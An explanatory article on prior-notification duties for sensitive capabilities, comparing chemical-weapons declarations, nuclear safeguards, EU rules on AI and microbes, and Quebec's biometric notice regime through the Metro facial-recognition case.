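# Duties to notify an authority before building a sensitive capability

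## What it means to give notice before building

A prior notification duty is a legal duty to tell an authority about a capability before anyone builds or uses it. On 6 September 2024 the grocery company Metro filed such a notice with Quebec's privacy regulator about a planned database of faces for spotting suspected thieves at its shop doors. Five months later the regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (2025), forbade the launch. The ban still stood in July 2026, under appeal, according to National Law Review's *The CAI's Facial Recognition Ruling* (2026).

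States must give notice of nuclear facilities and plants that make chemical-warfare agents, laboratories must give notice of work with engineered microbes, and AI companies must give notice of their largest models. The builder is the company, public body or state that creates the capability and must notify the authority. The duty applies when there is a trigger, which may be a quantity, a function or a decision to build. A numerical trigger is called a threshold. Most of these laws also set a lead time, the minimum interval between the notice and a fixed event such as the start of construction.

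### Notices, licences, registers and reports

If a builder only has to give notice, the project can go ahead when the authority does nothing. A licence requirement forbids the activity until the authority agrees, so the authority's inaction amounts to a refusal.

A duty to give notice and a requirement to get a licence can apply to the same act. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals*, require an American company to notify the bureau at least 45 days before exporting a Schedule 1 chemical. Schedule 1 is the most restricted list in the Chemical Weapons Convention and includes the nerve agent sarin. If export law also requires a licence, the company must still apply for that separately.

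A rule can call a filing a notification and still make the filer wait for the authority's decision. The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) covers contained use, which is work with genetically modified micro-organisms behind physical or other barriers. It sorts the work into four classes by risk and calls the user's filing a notification, yet work in classes 3 and 4 "may not proceed without the prior consent of the competent authority", which makes the requirement a licence. In the United States, a manufacturer of a new chemical files a "premanufacture notice" at least 90 days ahead, but since Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, the company must also wait until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reached a finding on the risk.

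Two arrangements fall between a simple duty to notify and a notice requirement that works as a licence. A standstill is a period after the notice during which the builder may not proceed. Silent approval lets the builder proceed if the authority has not objected by a deadline. For example, a new American plant for Schedule 1 chemicals counts as approved unless BIS tells the company otherwise within 30 days of receiving its declaration.

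Several other documents resemble notices but serve different purposes. A register entry records that something exists, and its timing need not depend on construction. Notices can supply the entries for a register. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the published text of the notification procedure in the EU's AI Act, developers notify the Commission of certain large models, and the Commission publishes a list of them. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), a model text for the agency's detailed arrangements with states, includes both incident reports and advance notices. A state must report a loss of nuclear material above an agreed limit within 72 hours, and a planned facility months before construction begins. A published safety policy, such as those several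 AI companies have issued, describes to the public how the company plans to treat a whole class of future systems, but it need not disclose that any particular system is coming.

### Five moments in the life of a capability

A law that requires notice "before building" might mean before any of at least five events: the decision to create the capability, the start of construction, the end of construction, the capability's first use, or a later change to it.

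Under the IAEA text, a state must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or to authorise building, whichever comes first. It must send a completed design questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, and another describing the facility as built at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives. It must also report any later significant modification as soon as it decides to make one.

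Most other regimes count the notice period back from first use. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention and reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a state to declare a new Schedule 1 plant at least 180 days before operations begin. The state sends the declaration to the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the treaty. American companies must file with BIS 200 days before production, which gives the US government about 20 days to meet its own deadline. Quebec requires notice 60 days before a biometric bank, a stored collection of biometric characteristics or measurements, goes into service. None of these deadlines prevents a builder from constructing the plant or assembling the database before giving notice.

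The event that a notice period is counted from can therefore matter more than the number of days. Suppose a plant takes two years to build. If the owner must give notice 180 days before construction starts, the plant is still only drawings when the authority hears of it, but if notice is due 180 days before operations start, the owner may already have been building for about eighteen months.

Some lead times are too short for any review. For chemicals on the Convention's second list, which carry looser controls, a state declares its planned activities 60 days before the year begins. But it can add further activities with five days' warning, according to the treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists' site. With five days' warning, inspectors learn where to look but have little time to do anything else before the activity begins.

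Without a duty to report changes, a builder could declare a modest plant and enlarge it later without giving notice. Under the Convention, a state must give 180 days' notice of planned changes to what it has declared. Draft nuclear regulations from the UK government (2026) would require an operator to declare a change in a facility's purpose as soon as it decides on the change, and then to submit the final design 200 days before the work starts.

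AI models fit this sequence awkwardly because training is the construction, and a company can put a finished model into use almost at once. The AI Act gives the developer two weeks to give notice, starting when its model meets the legal condition or when it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company that has planned a very large training run may therefore owe the notice before the model is finished, while a company that meets the condition unexpectedly will owe it only after the model has met the condition.

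### The case for notice, and the case against

A builder knows what it plans, where, and with what equipment, but without notice an official may hear of the project only through a neighbour or a newspaper, or after an accident. A notice gives the authority some of that knowledge, though how much depends on the form. For a new Schedule 1 plant, the Convention requires the location and a detailed technical description, and for the main production site it also requires an inventory of equipment and detailed diagrams. The AI Act requires the notice itself to contain only what is necessary to demonstrate that the model meets the condition. Builders also do not always understand their own projects. National Law Review reports that during the inquiry into Metro's plan, one supplier said he "had no idea" how the system created facial signatures, because he only resold it.

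A duty to notify also reduces what an inspector has to prove. Failure to declare a plant is a breach in itself, so the inspector does not have to show what its owner intended, as they would if hiding the plant were merely suspicious.

Early notice can also save money. The Convention allows each state one main production site for Schedule 1 chemicals, its "single small-scale facility", and caps each reaction vessel there at 100 litres. If a design includes a 150-litre vessel, an engineer can correct the drawing in minutes. Once the vessel is installed, correcting the mistake means scrapping equipment, and the owner has a reason to fight it. Nuclear specialists make a similar case for "safeguards by design", the practice of planning for international inspection from the earliest stages of a project. Whitlock (2024) describes it as a way to make safeguards more efficient and reduce the burden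 on operators. Foro Nuclear's *International Safeguards in the Design of Radioactive Waste Management Programmes*, a summary of guidance for designers, also cites lower costs and fewer retrofits. However, the practice is voluntary and, as Whitlock stresses, replaces none of a state's reporting duties, so it is good evidence for early discussion but weaker evidence for making notice compulsory. Most of the saving is also lost if the law requires notice only shortly before first use.

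Lead time also lets the authority prepare. A state that plans a new Schedule 1 plant must conclude an agreement with the OPCW on detailed inspection procedures before the plant begins to operate, and the months after the declaration give the two sides time to negotiate it.

But giving notice burdens both the builder and the authority. The builder has to write the descriptions, disclose plans it might prefer to keep from competitors, and sometimes wait. The authority has to read the notices and keep them secure. Lawmakers acknowledge this burden when they exempt small builders, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.

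Giving notice may also change nothing, at least for a long time. On 2 October 2020, the printing company Transcontinental declared a biometric bank for controlling access to its premises, according to a later decision of the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec. The company was ordered to stop using facial recognition and destroy the data almost four years later, on 4 September 2024, according to Kashdaran in *Company Ordered to Cease Using Facial Recognition Technology to Monitor Access*.

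That history is a reason to doubt notices that nobody has to answer by a fixed date. It is a weaker reason to doubt notice requirements in general, because the obvious alternative, a licence for every project, would require the authority to decide every case, including the harmless ones. Notices let the authority focus on the projects where it sees a problem, but this works only if it has the staff to read them and the powers to act on them in time.

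### The regimes side by side

The table lists six regimes and, for contrast, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a US security programme that lapsed in July 2023. An asterisk marks a duty that can fall due after the capability exists. In the AI row, training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Regime | What is built | Trigger | Lead time | Authority | Legal effect of the notice |
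|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Plant for Schedule 1 chemicals | Plan to operate such a plant; small research laboratories exempt | 180 days before operations | OPCW Technical Secretariat | Opens the plant to inspection; the OPCW and the state must agree inspection procedures before operations |
| Quebec biometrics | Biometric bank | Creation of a bank of any size | 60 days before service | Commission d'accès à l'information | No approval needed, but the Commission can set conditions, suspend or forbid service, or order destruction |
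| Nuclear safeguards (IAEA model text) | Nuclear facility | Decision to build or to authorise building | At the decision; 180 days before construction; 180 days before first nuclear material | IAEA | Supplies design information for inspections; gives the IAEA no veto |
| US new-chemicals law | New chemical substance | Substance absent from the EPA's inventory | 90 days before manufacture or import | EPA | Standstill until the EPA reaches a finding on risk |
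| EU contained use | Premises for work with modified micro-organisms | First use of the premises; later work according to risk class | Before first use; waiting time varies by class | National competent authority | Class 2 work may start at once in premises already cleared for that class; classes 3 and 4 need consent |
| EU AI Act* | General-purpose AI model | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | None; notice within two weeks after the model meets the condition or is known to be going to meet it | European Commission | No standstill; the model counts as one with "systemic risk" unless the developer rebuts this |
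| US chemical security screening (lapsed 2023)* | Stock of dangerous chemicals | Listed chemical at or above a set quantity | None; filing within 60 days after the site acquired the stock | Department of Homeland Security | The department sorted sites by risk and required security plans from the high-risk ones |

The contained-use row shows how one regime can require only notice for less dangerous work but approval for more dangerous work. Under the European Union directive, a laboratory whose premises are already cleared for class 2 work can start such work as soon as it files its notice. For class 3 work in premises already cleared for that class, the laboratory must wait for the authority's written decision, which is due within 45 days.

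The American screening programme covered sites that already held the chemicals, so its filings could not have prevented a stock from being built up. Under the AI Act, notice can come early or late, and the Commission can designate a model as subject to the rules even if nobody has filed a notice. A developer that does notify may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission rejects arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated.

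A table of legal provisions cannot show whether authorities scrutinize a notice or just file it. That depends on how lawmakers define a trigger that covers dangerous projects and exempts the rest, how builders avoid that trigger, and whether anyone reviews the notice while the answer can still affect what the builder does.

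## Chemical facilities: triggers set by lists and quantities

Armies used phosgene as a poison gas in the First World War, and chemical companies now use it to make plastics. Requiring notice from every maker of a poisonous chemical would bring in declarations from many ordinary factories, while requiring it only from makers of acknowledged weapons would miss the factories that could switch to making them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, addresses this problem by listing chemicals and attaching quantities to the lists. Quantity is an easily measured proxy for danger. Inspectors can check a weight against a plant's records, but the records may not show what the owner intends to do with the product.

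### Three Schedules and a remainder

Under the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, states place a chemical on one of three lists, called Schedules, after weighing the risk it poses against its legitimate uses. Schedule 1 covers chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, that pose a high risk and have "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Their uses include flame retardants, printing ink and insecticides, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide.

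Schedule 1 differs from Schedule 3 largely in the size of the legitimate trade in its chemicals. Past use as a weapon is a reason to put a chemical in either schedule, so the schedules do not simply rank chemicals by how poisonous they are.

A fourth class covers "unscheduled discrete organic chemicals", which include acetone and nearly every other identifiable carbon compound that is on none of the lists. States report the larger plants that make them. According to a US government rule reproduced in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the purpose is to identify facilities capable of producing chemical-warfare agents or the precursors used to make them. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

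| Class | Declaration due above this quantity per year | Routine inspection possible above | What the state sends in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g per facility for research, medical or pharmaceutical work; any amount at the state's main site or for protective purposes | Every declared facility | Description of a new facility, 180 days before operations; forecast, 90 days before each year |
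| Schedule 2 | 1 kg of BZ, an incapacitating agent; 100 kg of either of two other toxic chemicals; 1 tonne of a listed precursor | Ten times the declaration threshold | Forecast, 60 days before each year |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Forecast, 60 days before each year |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | Nothing |

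The thresholds range from 100 grams to 200 tonnes. Producers of chemicals with higher thresholds have to report in less detail. In the United States, a producer of Schedule 1 chemicals reports its output to the nearest gram, while a producer of Schedule 3 chemicals reports only a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes.

The Convention also limits how much of the Schedule 1 chemicals may be made and held. A research, medical or pharmaceutical plant outside the state's main site may make at most 10 kilograms a year, and a whole country may hold at most one tonne at any time. A company that made 15 kilograms in a year at such a plant would breach the Convention even if it had declared the plan in advance.

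The treaty has a small gap at exactly 100 grams, because it exempts laboratories that make less and requires declarations from plants that make more. The American rule requires a company to file a declaration only above 100 grams.

### Notices before the event and reports after it

The Convention uses "declaration" for reports of both planned and past activities. Its clearest requirement for prior notice applies to new Schedule 1 facilities. When one state transfers a Schedule 1 chemical to another, both must also notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead, however small the amount. This rule proved too strict for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison with medical and diagnostic uses. Since 1999, states have been able to give notice as late as the time of transfer for medical or diagnostic transfers of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin.

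The yearly forecasts also give prior notice, but they cover the coming year's production, and the plant may already exist. For a Schedule 2 plant, the forecast gives the plant's location and capacity, the planned quantities and their purpose. The Convention does not require the company to wait for a reply, and the OPCW has up to a year after the first declaration to make its first inspection.

All other declarations cover past activity. States have 90 days after the end of each year to report that year's activity at their Schedule 1, 2 and 3 plants. They file no forecast for other organic chemicals. If a company opens a plant on 1 January 2027 and makes 500 tonnes of acetone that year, its government must add the plant to the national list within 90 days of the start of 2028. By then, the plant may have been running for almost fifteen months.

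The drafters asked for early notice where few people have a good reason to build a plant. For acetone, where many do, they settled for a yearly list. That choice is defensible, but it gives the OPCW no chance to comment on a plant's design, even though the plant is listed only because somebody could convert it.

### One notice under the American rules

The Convention binds states, so an American company files its declaration with BIS, and the US government passes it on to the OPCW. The company's deadline is 20 days before the treaty's, which leaves the government time to do this.

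The other American deadlines have the same kind of margin. Exporters must give BIS 45 days' notice, while the treaty requires 30. A company must file its forecast for the coming year by 3 September, about a month before the government's own deadline of 2 October. The size of the margin is a matter of convenience. The forecast was due on 3 August until the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) gave companies another 30 days and left itself less time.

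For example, a pharmaceutical research company that has never declared a facility might plan to make 80 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical on 1 September 2027 and another 40 grams on 1 November. Neither batch exceeds the 100-gram threshold, but the year's total of 120 grams does, so the company must declare the facility by 13 February 2027, 200 days before production starts.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
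| 13 February 2027 | Last day for the company to file with BIS |
| 5 March 2027 | Last day for the US government to send the declaration to the OPCW, 180 days ahead |
| 15 March 2027 | BIS's 30 days to object run out, if it received the filing on 13 February |
| 1 September 2027 | The company makes the first batch; the 200-day period for an initial inspection ends |
| 3 September 2027 | Forecast for 2028 due, if the company expects to exceed 100 grams again |
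| 28 February 2028 | Report on 2027 production due |

The filing consists of three forms, a technical description of the facility and a detailed diagram of the areas the company is declaring. According to the US handbook *Schedule 1 Information and Forms*, it does not include production figures. The duty to file yearly forecasts and reports begins only 200 days after the initial declaration. In this example, the company therefore does not have to state that it made 120 grams until the report due on 28 February 2028, six months after the first batch. Before production starts, BIS learns where the work will happen, how the company has laid out the site and that the company plans to exceed 100 grams, but not necessarily by how much.

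The Convention requires each state to approve research, medical and pharmaceutical plants that make more than 100 grams. The United States meets that requirement by treating a plant as approved if BIS does not respond within 30 days. The same rule applies to the yearly declarations, so the approval renews each time BIS stays silent. The rule lists no grounds for refusal. An official may well study the diagram closely, but approval does not legally require it.

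If a company files on the last day, BIS has until 15 March to object, but the United States must declare the plant to the OPCW by 5 March. The government may therefore have to declare the plant before it has decided whether to allow it.

The international inspection is a firmer check because an OPCW team compares the facility with its description. Under the American rule, a new plant is subject to an initial inspection within 200 days of filing, a period that ends on the day the company in the example starts work. The rule does not require production to wait for the inspection, but the Convention requires the state and the OPCW to agree on inspection procedures before production begins.

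The American rule does not cover Department of Defense facilities. They do not file with BIS, but the United States must still submit declarations for them to the OPCW. When BIS revised its rules in 2006, the only two American facilities authorized to make Schedule 1 chemicals for "protective purposes", such as testing gas masks, belonged to the department. Private companies may not make these chemicals for such purposes.

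### Rules that make the number hold

The American rule applies its 100-gram threshold to the total of all Schedule 1 chemicals that a facility makes in a calendar year, so a company cannot count each batch separately. A facility that makes 60 grams of one and 60 grams of another is over the threshold. Production includes synthesising a listed chemical and purifying it out of another material. It also includes making a listed chemical as an intermediate step towards another product, unless the chemical exists too briefly to be isolated. A facility can withdraw its declaration at any time, but it must then file again 200 days before it exceeds 100 grams.

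The total resets each January and covers only one facility, not everything a company owns. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the Convention partly offsets the annual reset by requiring a declaration from any site that exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years, so a company cannot escape the duty to declare by pausing for a year.

Mixtures need their own rule because traces of a listed chemical can turn up in products that are not weapons. In the United States, a facility does not have to count Schedule 1 chemicals in a mixture if they make up less than 0.5% of it by weight or by volume, whichever is lower. The exemption applies only to "unavoidable by-products or impurities", so a company cannot use it by making a listed chemical on purpose and diluting it. Above the limit, the company counts only the listed chemical, not the solvent.

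A chemical's concentration can matter more than its quantity. A 100-kilogram waste stream containing 0.4% of a Schedule 1 chemical holds 400 grams of it, four times the declaration threshold, but the facility counts that amount as zero because the concentration is so low.

The American limit for Schedule 2 mixtures differs from the OPCW's guidelines. In 2009, the OPCW's member states agreed on limits for mixtures containing the three toxic chemicals in part A of the Schedule. Mixtures with 1% or less are exempt, and those with between 1% and 10% are exempt only if the yearly amount of the chemical stays below the inspection threshold. The American limit was 30% until July 2023, when BIS lowered it to 10% (*Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, Federal Register, 2023). BIS could not lower it further because a 1998 act of Congress forbids routine reporting requirements for mixtures containing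 less than 10%.

A plant that makes 25 tonnes a year of a product containing 8% PFIB, one of the three chemicals, handles 2 tonnes of PFIB. That is twenty times the declaration threshold and twice the inspection threshold. The OPCW guidelines call for a declaration, but the American rule does not. The practical difference seems small. BIS expected its 2023 change to create few or no new reporting duties, because two of the chemicals are military items under separate controls and the third is a by-product of plants that already declare under the organic-chemicals class. Still, for nearly fourteen years the same treaty threshold applied to a 20% mixture in one country and not in another.

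The sale of a plant during the year could also split its yearly total between two owners. If the seller of a declared facility made 70 grams before the sale and the buyer makes 60 grams afterwards, neither has exceeded the 100-gram threshold. Under the American rule, one of them can report for the whole year, but the buyer can do so only if it has the seller's records. Otherwise both must file part-year declarations, even though each is below the threshold, and BIS adds the amounts together. If the total is not above 100 grams, BIS returns the declarations without keeping a copy, to protect confidential business information. The rule applies only to facilities already declared, so it does not bring new ones to BIS's attention.

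### The poison that was on no list

All of these rules depend on the chemical being on a list. On 4 March 2018, an attacker in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent to try to assassinate Sergei Skripal, a Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury on 30 June led to a death. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) reports that its Technical Secretariat confirmed the identity of the chemical and found that it was "unscheduled". The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* identifies it as a Novichok, a type of agent the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The list therefore omitted a weapon older than the treaty, which is a worse failure than being slow to add a new one.

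Before the list changed, a plant making the Salisbury agent would not have had to make a Schedule 1 declaration, however much it produced. The nearest trigger applied to organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, at 30 tonnes a year. That is 300,000 times the 100-gram threshold, and a plant that reached it would only have had to file a report on the previous year.

Adding the chemical took more than a year. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed two new families of nerve agents on 16 October 2018, and the OPCW's Executive Council recommended them in January 2019. A recommended change takes effect without a vote of the full membership if no state objects within 90 days, but Russia objected. Russia also had a rival proposal for five families, which the Council had declined to adopt in February, and Burundi forced a further decision on it. Both proposals included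 the Salisbury chemical, according to CBW Events, a website that follows chemical and biological weapons diplomacy. The dispute went to the annual conference of member states, where Russia dropped its opposition after the others accepted a proposal of its own, which became the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The conference adopted both changes by consensus on 27 November 2019.

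No state had to ratify the changes, as the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirmed. They took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the first proposal and more than two years after the attack. This was the first time states had updated the Schedules. The OPCW's staff could not have acted sooner by themselves, because the Secretariat has no power to bring an unlisted chemical under the rules.

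States tried to write the new entries so that they would also cover compounds invented later. A family entry covers every compound that fits a structural description, whether or not anyone has made it. The example compounds in the three governments' proposal had no known numbers in the standard registry of chemicals. Family entries widen the list a great deal, but a compound outside the description still triggers no duty.

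When a chemical is added to the list, some facilities may already be working with it and could not have given notice in time. A laboratory might have been working lawfully with one of the new chemicals for years before June 2020. The Convention has no deadline for such cases, so the Secretariat set one in the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). New facilities came under the ordinary 180-day rule. A state with an undeclared facility already at work had to declare it after the fact, by 2 October 2020, if the work was to continue in 2021. The Secretariat did not ask these facilities to stop work in the meantime.

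### What the ban covers beyond the lists

The Convention's ban does not depend on its lists, which gives its defenders a strong reply to the charge that the lists are incomplete. Article II defines chemical weapons as all toxic chemicals and their precursors, except those intended for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The annex containing the Schedules states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The agent used in Salisbury in March 2018 was therefore a chemical weapon two years before it appeared in Schedule 1. A laboratory that makes 50 grams of sarin to poison someone also breaks the ban, even though the amount is below the declaration threshold.

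The purpose criterion covers unlisted poisons intended as weapons, but it is much less useful for notification. A duty to declare any chemical intended as a weapon would apply only to people already breaking the law, who would not file a declaration. An honest company also could not easily tell from a general standard of purpose whether it had to file, whereas it can check a list and weigh its output. The drafters therefore used purpose to define the offence and lists to decide who must report.

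Listing the Novichoks earlier might not have prevented the Salisbury attack, because people planning an assassination would not declare their laboratory 180 days ahead. But it would have obliged states to declare any lawful work with these agents above the thresholds, and made an undeclared production site a breach in itself.

The Convention relies on national governments to control chemicals that are unlisted or below the thresholds. Article VI requires each state to ensure that people on its territory make and use toxic chemicals, listed or not, only for permitted purposes, and Article VII requires it to make violations a crime. A government can meet those duties with licences, police work or its own notification rules. The OPCW receives no advance notice about unlisted chemicals, whatever the quantity.

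## Biometric databases: triggers set by function

Quebec requires a builder to give notice of a system if it uses measurements of the body to establish who someone is. The law contains no list of devices and no minimum number of faces or fingerprints. A fingerprint reader on a stockroom door therefore requires notice, as does a much larger and more expensive set of cameras that compares every shopper with a list of suspects.

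Because Quebec's trigger depends on what a system does, Quebec doesn't need the counting rules that the chemical regime needs for mixtures, yearly totals and plants sold in mid-year. But people can disagree about what a system does. In the best-documented case, Metro and the Commission d'accès à l'information disagreed about whether a camera that recognises a suspected thief "verifies" that person's identity.

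### Two overlapping duties

Both of Quebec's duties come from a 2001 law, the Act to establish a legal framework for information technology. Section 44, which covers the use of biometrics, prohibits requiring a person to have their identity verified or confirmed by a process that captures biometric characteristics or measurements, unless the person expressly consents and the Commission has been told beforehand. Section 45, which covers storage, requires anyone who creates a biometric bank to disclose it to the Commission promptly, and at least 60 days before it enters service.

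Section 44 restricts what the builder may do after giving notice, though it sets no number of days. As quoted in the Metro decision of the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec, it requires the builder to use as few characteristics as possible, and only ones that nobody can capture without the person's knowledge. If a scan reveals something else, such as a sign of illness, the builder may not base a decision on it. The builder must also destroy the measurements once the reason for checking the person's identity no longer applies.

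Most systems trigger both sections. A time clock that reads fingerprints stores a template for each worker, which makes a bank, and compares each finger with the templates, which is an identity check. A lock that compares a worker's finger with a template held only on that worker's own card triggers only the section on identity checks, because it has no central store. It is less clear whether section 45 covers a collection that nobody means to use for identification, such as recordings of how patients walk. Its opening words mention no purpose, but the Commission d’accès à l’information's *Rapport annuel d’activités et de gestion 2024-2025* (2025) describes the duty as applying to banks that organisations build to identify or authenticate people.

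Both duties apply regardless of size. Metro, which owns 999 food stores and 639 pharmacies in Quebec and Ontario, owes the same notice as a workshop with a dozen employees and a fingerprint lock. Many small systems therefore require filings, and a builder can't avoid the duties by keeping its database just below a size limit.

Until September 2022, section 45 required builders to disclose the creation of a bank beforehand but set no minimum interval. An amendment then added the 60-day period, which guarantees the Commission time to react.

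### What the form covers and what the Commission can do

Builders file on the Commission's form, and its published decisions show part of the form's contents. The builder gives the date it created the bank and the date the bank will enter service. Question 24 covers the duty to obtain valid, express consent from each person. Questions 25 and 26 cover people's ability to withdraw consent and the other means of identification the builder must offer to those who refuse.

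Metro left question 24 blank. It answered that it planned no alternative for people who refused, who would have to stay out of the participating shops. These questions follow the legal requirements so closely that an honest builder whose plan breaks the rules will reveal the breach in its notice. An official can learn much less about whether a chemical plant is lawful from a diagram of it.

The form is less useful for judging whether a system works. National Law Review reports that the Commission's inquiry into Metro's plan found limited evidence of accuracy, and that one supplier could not give error rates because the algorithm belonged to someone else. A company cannot report error rates on the form if its supplier does not know them, so the Commission had to discover this by asking.

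Under section 45, the Commission may make any order about how a builder makes, uses, consults, shares, stores or destroys a bank. It may suspend or forbid the bank's entry into service, or order its destruction, if the bank breaches those orders or "otherwise" infringes privacy. Unlike the American rule for Schedule 1 plants, section 45 does not treat the Commission's silence as approval. A company that hears nothing for 60 days may start, but the Commission keeps these powers and can still order it to stop.

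### Metro's 165 days

Metro planned a pilot project against shoplifting and fraud in some of its Metro, Super C and Jean Coutu shops. Staff would take pictures from surveillance footage of incidents that involved adults and had led to police intervention, and add them to a bank. Cameras would capture the face of everyone who entered or left, software would compare it with the bank, and a match would alert the shop's managers.

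The company meant to test two products. One located 56 points on a face and measured features such as the distance between the eyes. The other used artificial intelligence to generate a mathematical signature from a picture of the face. Both converted the face of every passing customer into numbers, whether or not the customer had ever stolen anything.

| Date | Days since notice | What happened |
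|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2024 | 0 | The Commission received Metro's notice |
| 2 October 2024 | 26 | The Commission opened an investigation and asked Metro to suspend the launch while it lasted |
| 17 October 2024 | 41 | Metro agreed by email not to start |
| 18 October 2024 | 42 | The investigator delivered a preliminary report |
| 1 November 2024 | 56 | The Commission warned Metro that it might forbid the launch |
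| 5 November 2024 | 60 | The minimum interval between notice and service ended |
| 18 December 2024 | 103 | Metro sent its objections |
| 18 February 2025 | 165 | The Commission forbade the launch |

By day 60 the Commission had opened an investigation, questioned the company and explained its legal objection in writing, but it had not ordered anything. Section 45 does not suspend the 60-day period when an investigation begins, so from 5 November until the prohibition 105 days later, the pause depended on Metro's promise. A less cooperative company could have switched the cameras on, and the Commission would have had to respond afterwards.

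Metro agreed voluntarily to wait, but it must have known that the Commission could answer such a launch with a suspension order. The notice still mattered, because without it the Commission would not have known there was a project to ask about.

The Commission could hardly have issued a final ban within the 60 days, because it must warn a company and invite its comments before making an order. It allowed 60 days for the reply in the Transcontinental case earlier the same year, and Metro took 47 days to reply. With a 60-day reply period, the Commission could forbid a biometric database by day 60 only if it sent the warning on the day the notice arrived. The lead time is long enough for officials to read a notice and raise concerns, but a contested decision needs either a longer standstill or a temporary suspension.

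### Whether recognising a face verifies an identity

Metro accepted that it was creating a biometric bank and owed notice under section 45. It disputed that section 44 applied, which would also require Metro to get the express consent of everyone whose face the cameras checked. Its representative told the investigator that getting such consent from suspects was impossible. If section 44 applied, the project could not go ahead as designed.

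Metro argued that section 44 covers confirming or validating an identity, and that identifying someone is a different act. The two acts do differ technically. A phone that checks whether its user is its owner compares one face with one stored template. A camera system used to spot thieves compares each face with many templates and has no claimed identity to test. Specialists in biometrics usually call the single comparison "verification" and the search "identification".

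The Commission replied that Metro had misread the section, which says "verification or confirmation", not "confirmation or validation". It read the two words as covering different operations, with confirmation comparing one face with one template and verification searching through many. It relied on dictionaries that define identity as what makes a person recognisable among others, and on the heading above section 44, which refers to methods of identification.

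Metro's biometric database would not necessarily have contained names, but the Commission said that a face template is itself part of a person's identity because it distinguishes that person from everyone else. It added that the record stored with each picture could include a police file number, which someone might use to trace the name.

The company also argued that the process has separate stages: the software captures measurements when it extracts a template from a picture, and the later comparison only reuses data it already has. On this view, no single stage both captures a measurement and checks an identity, so section 44 never applies. The Commission pointed out that fingerprint locks, face-unlocked phones and biometric time clocks all work in the same stages, so the section would cover almost nothing if the argument succeeded.

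Finally, Metro relied on a rule in Quebec's private-sector privacy law that lets a company reuse information for a compatible purpose or to prevent fraud, since it already had the surveillance footage. The Commission held that filming a face and extracting measurements from it are separate collections of information, so the rule did not cover the extraction.

The Commission's strongest reply is the one about stages, because Metro's reading would have exempted the devices that section 44 most obviously covers. Its treatment of "verification" is easier to challenge, since it gives the word nearly the opposite of its usual technical meaning. The Commission defended it by saying that privacy laws in Canada have quasi-constitutional status and call for a broad reading. A practical argument also supports the Commission, since under Metro's reading a company would need consent to check one employee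 at a door but not to scan every customer in a supermarket.

Even if Metro was right about section 44, section 45 still required it to disclose the bank. A legislature that defines triggers by function can expect disputes over what its verbs mean. A second trigger based on a different function helps ensure that the authority at least learns of the project during such a dispute.

After finding that section 44 applied, the Commission held that Metro was "requiring" the check, because customers could not enter a participating shop without a scan. It also held that running the database without the consent the law demands infringed privacy, and that section 45 allowed it to forbid the database on that ground. It declined at that stage to weigh the intrusion against Metro's interest in protecting its staff and stock.

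### The second decision

The Commission ruled in Metro's favour on 1 April 2026, 572 days after the notice. According to National Law Review, it found that the project met the necessity test in Quebec's private-sector privacy law. Under that test, a company must first show that its aim is legitimate, important and real. It must then show that the collection serves the aim, intrudes as little as possible and does more good than harm.

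Metro supplied incident logs for the shops concerned, figures on the rising cost of security guards, and an estimate of about C$30 million in losses from theft by outsiders in 2024. It had already tried less intrusive measures. It limited the pilot to ten named shops, promised to discard the template of anyone who did not match, and capped storage at eighteen months. Some of these limits may have been in the plan from the beginning rather than resulting from the review.

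The Commission said it was "perplexed" by the weak evidence that the systems worked, and it warned that a database built on police reports rather than convictions creates a "presumption of guilt". It still allowed the collection, on conditions. The law firm Gowling WLG's *CAI strengthens its oversight of biometrics and SINs* describes a duty to report every six months for two years, particularly on false matches and bias in the algorithms. The Commission may change its decision if the reports are bad.

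Those reports may be more useful than anything on the original form. Nobody could know before the launch how often the software would flag the wrong customer in a Quebec supermarket, and a pilot in ten shops is a reasonable way to find out. But the finding of necessity does not allow Metro to begin. The Commission left its 2025 ruling on consent in place, and Metro's appeal was still before the Court of Québec in July 2026. If the court upholds the ruling, Metro will not be allowed to use the system, despite having shown a need for it.

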